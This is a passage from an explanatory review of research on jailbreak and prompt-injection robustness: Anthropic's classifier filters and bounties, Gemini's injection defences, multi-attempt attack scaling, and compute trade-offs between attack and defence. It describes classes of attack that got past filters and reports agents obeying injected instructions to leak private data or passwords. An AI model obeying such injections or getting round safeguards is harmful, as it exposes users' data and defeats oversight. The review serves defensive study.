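| Safety training | about 14% | 86% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% | – |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% | 4.4% |

On both sets of prompts, safety training stopped only a small share of the attacks and the filters stopped most of the rest. The bounty column probably understates the effect of training, because the testers wrote those prompts against a model that already had safety training and had reason to drop wording it refused. They also often changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards, which is probably why even an unprotected model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

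The filters' drawbacks looked modest. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter, without training it for the job, it caught fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run.

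However, the 4.4% figure comes from a static test. Sharma and colleagues also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak data, so the result may slightly overstate how well the filters work.

### The bounty and the public challenge

The bounty programme was an adaptive test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 actively took part. It gave them ten CBRN questions, described how the defence worked and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that answered all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the programme (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

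An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer.

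Many of the better scores came from exploiting the grading. Some testers asked vaguer, more innocent versions of the question, and others drew out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. The scores may therefore overstate the true leakage.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need good help with most of them. In their rough model, an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 60%, as the best tester did, and partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An attacker who could get the missing steps from a book or a knowledgeable friend would do much better. The steps are also probably not independent, since an attack that works on one is probably more likely to work on the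 next. The calculation shows why partial success may not help a beginner much, but it does not estimate the real risk.

A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it too strict to sell, and a more lenient system might not do as well. Sharma and colleagues later trained improved filters on the same subjects. These refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better on a sample of the bounty prompts, but this was also a static test, because the testers had not written those prompts to beat the improved filters.

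In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counts as participants the 339 people who got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

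Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep working against the same filters. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and then update the filters.

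The challenge's one-week limit also favoured the defence, since a criminal or a government might work for months. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) accept in *STACK* that human testing of this kind may represent attackers of low to medium skill, but warn that a time limit could make a system look much more secure than it is.

Anthropic reports that testers from the US and UK governments also developed a universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful conversations to avoid detection. It says it responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than just blocking that method. In May 2025, Anthropic offered another bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4.

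### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by looking for weaknesses in the first system and found two general types of attack that worked. One splits a harmful request into several harmless-looking pieces. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that the harm is hard to see without the question. Both exploit the fact that the two filters checked the question and the answer separately.

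Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks of this kind. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive poor advice. The gap between the two attacks is still concerning, because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

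The new system makes three changes:

- An exchange filter reads each answer together with the question that led to it.
- A cheap first stage checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive filter. A false alarm at the first stage therefore costs some computing time but does not cause a refusal.
- The first stage is a linear probe, which reads the internal activity of the chat model itself.

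At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers inside the model by a set of learned weights, adds them up, and converts the total to a probability. Since the chat model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

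A single odd token could easily set off such a probe, so training averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the system calls the second filter and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. However, McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got around monitors of internal activity.

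Testers attacked four versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk flaw whenever a single attack method got the system to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| | First generation | Exchange filter | Two stages, no probe | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost (first generation = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
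| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Attack attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk flaws found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Flaws per 100,000 attempts | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Methods that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original filters.

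Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. The first-generation system in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues tuned in the same way as the others, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new system refused about a third less than that, and the two intermediate versions refused even less. Most of the 87% fall therefore seems to come from changes made before the new design, such as different thresholds.

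The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found fourteen high-risk flaws in the first and final systems combined. Because the final system faced fewer attempts, there would be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the fourteen even if both systems were equally vulnerable. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed partway through. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the filters provide most of the protection.

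Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. The claim that there was no universal jailbreak depends on this strict standard. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. By that definition, the one high-risk flaw in the final system was a universal jailbreak, and it took 30 hours to find.

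The bounty testers found no method that got the two-stage version without a probe to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak depends on who takes part and what tools they have. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5, a later model with its own filters. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that a bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak.

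### Narrow coverage and refusals

Most of these results concern CBRN weapons. A filter trained on that subject does not block fraud or harassment, so Anthropic has to rely on other filters and on the model's training for those. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters also leave out some related harms. Anthropic lists scams without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets among the exclusions, though separate filters block some of the listed activities.

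Narrow coverage also helps explain the low refusal rates. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns the filtered subject, and the filter wrongly refuses half of those. It would then refuse only 0.05% of all traffic, the same as the final system's rate, but chemists would find the model nearly useless. The actual rate among chemists is surely lower than half, but it can't be worked out from the overall average. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

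Cybersecurity is harder to filter than chemical weapons because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company expects this margin to block some harmless work, such as fixing known bugs, and says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems.

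### Attacks on layered filters, and the developers' reply

Layers help most when an attack that gets past one will probably fail at the next, but an attacker can prepare for each layer in turn. McKenzie and colleagues built a layered defence from openly available models, and their adaptive attack against it succeeded on 71% of highly harmful requests, compared with 0% for an existing attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330.

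The second result is more worrying for Anthropic because it concerns a deployed system, and $330 is very little for a reusable attack. But that sum excludes the months of research needed to develop it. UK AISI adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with help, and that Anthropic designed the filters to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. UK AISI has withheld some details and all of the code to make the attack harder for less skilled people to reuse.

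Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get past its filters take far more effort to find when the filters are running, and that other safeguards can catch attackers while they search. UK AISI ran its attack from accounts that were exempt from bans. If each query instead had a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a ban, an attacker making 660,000 queries would lose about 66 accounts. That might not stop a well-funded group, but it would leave a pattern for the provider to find. UK AISI doubts that better filters for single conversations would be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

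Anthropic describes several safeguards of this kind. It runs more powerful classifiers on completed conversations, offers rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, and pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for them. It also updates its filters. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one recently discovered technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure covers only an attack Anthropic already knew about.

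Detection works only where the safeguards are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

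Many of the firms that supplied the contractors did not screen them well enough to keep out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic judged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these firms. That person would have needed a jailbreak only for the model's own training, not for the filters, and UK AISI found the training much easier to beat.

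Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search what the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. This suggests little misuse, although the model may have missed some, and the search came too late to block anything it found.

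## Prompt injection against agents: one attempt and many

Anthropic's filters protect against attacks by the model's own users. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out tasks, also reads text written by strangers. Any of those strangers can attempt a prompt injection, and can usually try more than once.

### Why agents give attackers repeated chances

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind study from May 2025, gives the example of a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarise unread email. An attacker sends that user a message containing instructions. Gemini calls a function to fetch the message. If Gemini follows the instructions, it calls another function to forward the user's private email to the attacker.

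An attacker can send another email with almost no effort, and gets another chance each time the user asks the agent for a summary. A single injection can also reach many people through a public web page or a shared document. If the injection works 0.2% of the time, it will succeed about 20 times in 10,000 readings. Account bans, which can stop a persistent jailbreaker, are less useful here because the account belongs to the victim. Attackers can rarely watch a stranger's agent respond, but they can often open their own account and practise on the same model.

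### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In the published tests, each conversation contained invented private information, such as a passport number, and the attack had to make Gemini send it out through an email or calendar function. The attacker did not know this information or the rest of the conversation, so the team developed each injection on one set of conversations and measured it on others. A success rate of 70% means that one fixed injection worked in 70% of the new conversations. Finding such an injection often took thousands of queries but cost less than $10 against an undefended Gemini 2.0.

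Google DeepMind tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with static injections, developed against the undefended model, and adaptive ones, developed against each defence. Across three kinds of attack, the adaptive injections did at least as well as the static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. The team suspects that in the other eight, the defence gave the search for injections poor feedback without making the model much safer. A tester who ran only adaptive attacks could therefore overrate some defences, and the team recommends running both kinds.

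The team trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks they had found. They generated thousands of successful injections, paired each with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email function but not on the calendar function, so that the team could check whether the resistance carried over to calendar attacks.

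On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then developed new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these results for the best injection of each kind:

| Function and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, branching search over rewrites | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, rewriting guided by the model's probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% |
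| Email, added random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, branching search over rewrites | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, rewriting guided by the model's probabilities | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, added random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and on the calendar function the best method still worked 94.6% of the time. The branching search found its best calendar injection after 2,160 queries, down from 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind says it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if it had stopped at the static test.

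A warning against revealing private information, placed in the prompt after the retrieved text, did much more in the calendar scenario. With the warning, the branching search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. This looks much better than the prompt defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but the warning suited the test unusually well because every attack tried to extract private information. Google DeepMind expects that it may fail against attacks that need several steps. It could also get in the way when users want an agent to share their details, as they sometimes do.

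The training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities. However, more capable versions were not automatically more robust, and the team sometimes found that a version that followed instructions better was also easier to attack.

### Claude Opus 4.5 over many attempts

Anthropic publishes prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts. The most widely quoted figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which collected attacks from a public contest and kept those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Anthropic's coding test was separate and had much lower rates, though VentureBeat presents the Gray Swan figures as coding results.

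If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula for repeated attempts would give about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred is large. Part of the explanation is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty, as harmful requests did in the data of Schaeffer and colleagues. If p is the chance of success per attempt in a scenario, (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so variation in p can only raise the average share that survives k attempts:

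E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (1 − E[p])^k

A simple pattern nearly reproduces all three figures. If attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

Attempts on the same scenario may also fail together. Attacks in a collection often share tactics, so a model that resists one will probably resist others like it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. Sending the same prompt a hundred times to a model that always chooses its most probable word amounts to one attempt. As a quick check, the paper suggests dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A result near 1 rules out plain repetition, though differently worded attempts can still fail for the same reason.

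Three numbers are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters to anyone deploying an agent. If some scenarios really are much harder to attack, a developer could limit the agent to similar tasks. But if the attacks are too much alike, a new tactic could succeed in scenarios where a hundred earlier attacks failed.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. If the attempts had been independent, the 200-attempt rates would have been about 45% with extended thinking and 75% without it.

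Anthropic also tested computer use, in which the model reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario. Without extended thinking, attacks succeeded 0.71% of the time on one attempt and 28.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The test apparently had only 14 scenarios, since Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 and every 200-attempt rate in this one is a multiple of one fourteenth. With so few scenarios, a perfect score is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 19% of similar scenarios.

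Anthropic's extra safeguards for computer use halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, both for a single attempt and within 200 attempts. They did less for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. With extended thinking, single-attempt success against that model fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the safeguards had no detectable benefit over 200 attempts, where success rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, which would be one more scenario out of 14.

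### Results for 2026 models

Attacks on computer use, which had a 0% success rate in the Opus 4.5 test, succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, both with extended thinking. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. In coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. Anthropic had said after the Opus 4.5 test that it would develop stronger attacks, so the worse result for computer use does not necessarily mean that the newer model was less robust.

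By July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its models scored so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting it. The replacement has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The table gives Anthropic's results with extended thinking and without extra safeguards, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have had OpenAI's own safeguards. The last column shows the attack success rate expected over multiple attempts if each attempt were independent and succeeded at the single-attempt rate.

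| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success over many attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, new benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 | 66% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 | 31% |

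The computer-use result shows how much scenarios can differ. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all of them in one scenario. Attacks therefore worked about 7.5% of the time there and never in the other 13, so the average describes none of the scenarios well. In coding, the successes were spread more widely. A persistent attacker broke a third of the scenarios, which a developer would not guess from the 0.56% rate alone.

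Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on every test. In the browser, Opus 4.8 failed on 31.5% of attempts and in 81 of the 129 scenarios. But comparisons between models depend heavily on the test. On the new benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 was more robust than Claude Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 5.9% within 15 attempts. In the browser test, Mythos 5 was less robust, with attacks succeeding on 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol was more robust than its sister model Luna on Anthropic's benchmark, with success rates of 20.0% and 43.9%, but slightly less robust in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates in those tests of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. An automated attacker that sent attacks directly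 to Sol through chat succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

Safeguards outside the model could greatly reduce attack success in the browser. In an earlier test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its original browser safeguards reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which checks incoming text for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but each scenario allowed only ten attempts, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can make hundreds.

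Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker, who can practise on the same scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. But the coding test favoured Opus 5 in one respect, because Anthropic used attacks that Shade had learned on earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

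### Attackers that learn from failure

In all these results, an attacker who makes many attempts succeeds less often than the independence formula predicts. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues shows that the formula's prediction can also be too low. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the agent's earlier replies and whether each attempt succeeded, but the agent starts every round with no memory of the others, as it would if an attacker kept opening new sessions.

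The 15-round success rates given earlier, 8.3–19.0%, come from the paper's ICML 2026 abstract. A revised version lowers them to 7.9–16.8%. The table gives the revised rates and the number of new successes per round across all 945 runs.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | New successes per round since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 16 |
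| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 7.4 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 4.6 |

In the first round, 0.3% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed 4.7% of the time, but the observed rate for the three models together was 11.4%. The success rate jumped in the second and third rounds, as soon as the attacker had seen a reply, and was still rising when the test stopped.

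Jain and colleagues confirmed on three scenarios that feedback caused much of the increase. With 15 attempts each, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without this history never succeeded. In a separate test, memory also helped the defender. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the agent started each round afresh, but in 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. Many real agents cannot benefit from such memory because injections reach them in unrelated sessions.

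An attack that worked once often worked again on the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences, 67% of the replays worked against the same model, but only 12% worked against a different one. The rate of transfer varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

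Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, but their weaknesses differed. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's password in 30 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In another scenario, the attacker invented authority to change a conference paper's review scores. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular job.

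The absolute success rates depend on which model attacks and how success is scored. With Opus as the attacker, 53 of 315 attacks succeeded, compared with 17 of 315 with GPT-5.4. A broader definition of success raises the total from 108 to 152, partly because it counts cases where the agent only repeated something the attacker had written. The agents produced text without using real tools, so no successful attack made a payment or stole a file.

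### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testing every system hundreds or thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict high-attempt success from smaller samples. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which used random variations of harmful requests, fitted the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

Here, a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly success rises. If b is 0.25, making 16 times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, which means taking the square root of the success rate. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time would reach 32% with 16 times as many attempts, and 56% with 256 times as many. The researchers used the curve to forecast results using data from a tenth of the attempts. The curve fitted many models well, but for some, including GPT-4o, success seemed to rise slightly faster than the curve at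 high N.

For Opus 4.5, a power law fitted to Gray Swan's attack success rates at one and ten attempts predicts 68% at a hundred, much closer to the actual 63% than the independence formula's 99%. The same power law predicts 87% at a thousand attempts. But the simple pattern described earlier, with 37% of scenarios unbreakable, also fits the data, and it predicts 63% at any larger number of attempts. Results up to a hundred attempts are not enough to tell which prediction is right.

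As the model used by Feng and colleagues implied, differences in difficulty can produce a power law without any change in how the model behaves from one attempt to the next. Suppose that the density of scenarios with success rate p is proportional to p^(c−1) when p is small. For large k, the share that survives k attempts is then roughly proportional to:

∫ e^(−kp) · p^(c−1) dp, which is proportional to k^(−c)

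When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of scenarios still unbroken, so this agrees with the formula from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. But any real test has a finite number of scenarios, and once only the hardest breakable one is left, its chance of remaining unbroken shrinks exponentially with further attempts. *Escaping Alignment* argues that this explains why other researchers have seen power laws give way to faster growth at high N. A developer who extends the curve to millions of users would therefore need to know whether the change comes from the model or could be due to the size of the test set.

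Jones and colleagues forecast something different, the highest probability of a harmful answer among a large number of requests. They use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. A developer can estimate a tiny probability without waiting for the harmful answer to appear, by calculating how likely the model is to produce a specific piece of text. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests above each score, using only the highest scores. Extending the line gives the score that about one request in n should exceed. In terms of the original probabilities, this means:

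−log(highest p among n requests) ≈ C · n^(−d)

C and d come from the fitted line. The equation has the same form as the power law for repeated attempts, but n counts different requests instead of attempts on each one. For example, suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 100 requests and one in a million among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the left-hand side by 0.75, so the forecast is about one in 32,000 for 10,000 requests and one in 2,400 for 100,000.

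As the earlier figures for misuse showed, most of these forecasts came within a factor of ten when Jones and colleagues extrapolated a hundredfold. That is imprecise, but more useful than reporting zero failures. They also compared their method with a log-normal curve, which underestimated the single worst request moderately and the share of requests above a dangerous threshold severely. A small error in how far the tail extends can cause a large error in how many requests lie beyond a given point.

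Such forecasts do not cover an attacker who learns from each reply, which matters a great deal for prompt injection. In the test by Jain and colleagues, the number of successes per round rose fivefold after the first round, and a forecast based only on first-round attacks could not have predicted this increase.

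## Experiments that vary attacker and defender compute

The attackers in the test by Jain and colleagues improved with practice, but the agents they faced could not increase their effort in response. To find out which side gains when both use more compute, researchers have to vary attack and defence in the same experiment. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, varied both.

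### Classifiers of many sizes

Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so these experiments needed no automatic judge. The attack success rate is the share of examples that a model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. The main attack was gradient-based and added ten tokens to the end of each text.

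Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's 2024 account of the early results, reports that chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than a doubling in size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that larger chat models took more compute to attack but were not proportionally harder to jailbreak.

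Extra spending by the attacker had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed a straight line:

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

The odds of success therefore grow as κ^a. If a were 0.5, an attacker would have to quadruple the computation to double the odds. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though not on every task.

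### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 examples against the current version of the model and added the results, with the correct labels, to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data, and strengthened the attack for the next round.

Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed about the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

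The training carried over to only some new attacks. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, no model resisted well. Training on random tokens, a much weaker attack, gave small models some protection against the gradient attack, but it protected large models less. FAR.AI's earlier account reported the opposite, but the later paper covers a wider range of model sizes.

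### The exchange rate between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues counted arithmetic operations. Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, and the defender also pays for the search for attacks to train on. For each model, they plotted the computation A that an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples against the computation D that the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope s means:

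A ∝ D^s

If the slope s is 1, doubling both sides' compute leaves the attack success rate unchanged. Every slope in the study was below 1, so the attack success rate rose when both sides doubled their compute. If s were 0.5 and the defender used a hundred times as much compute, the attacker would need only ten times as much to keep the same success rate. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

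These slopes describe how compute requirements grow, not which side needs more compute. A is the compute needed to attack one example, and each attacker must use it again for the next example. D is the compute the defender uses once for all future users. A universal jailbreak would remove much of the defender's advantage, because one attacker could find it and share it.

The lines for larger models also lay higher and further to the left, so attacking them took more compute relative to defending them. Howe and colleagues expect that, if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models that are small by current standards.

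Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on the defender's costs by reanalysing the Pythia data, using a method registered in advance. Canale measured how much adversarial training each model needed before a gradient attack of 128 steps succeeded on at most 10% of examples. The required computation grew as N^α, with these estimates of α:

| Task | α | 95% interval | Extra defence cost for a model ten times larger |
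|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |

Pretraining a Pythia model that is ten times larger takes ten times as much compute, so defence takes up a smaller share of the compute budget as models grow. On spam, this share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters.

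The compute an attacker needs for 128 steps also grows tenfold, because each step runs the target model. This fits the idea that defenders gain as models grow, but the increase comes only from running a larger model. An attacker could avoid much of it by developing the attack on a small model and transferring it to the large one.

The estimates of α may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds of training and large ones as few as five, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models, which probably inflated the estimates of how much compute the small models needed. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but α estimated from them alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The estimates also apply only when the developer trains on the right attack. After training on random tokens, no model of any size reduced the gradient attack's success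 rate to 10%.

A second experiment by Canale shows more clearly how much the defender's knowledge matters. Canale planted a hidden trigger in Qwen2.5 chat models that made them print a fixed sentence. With the trigger included in the safety training, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size, but without it, 4,096 examples were enough at only one of five sizes. Canale planted the trigger using added parameters that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually hard to remove.

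### Letting the model reason for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that lets OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer before answering, without training them on the attacks in the study. Unlike adversarial training, this defence does not require the developer to anticipate the attack.

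In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the space with examples of wrong answers, and another used a language model that revised its approach after each failure, up to 25 times. At any fixed level of attacker effort, the success rate of the many-example attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks initially became more successful as reasoning increased from a very low level, apparently because the model needed to think to follow the attacker's pattern.

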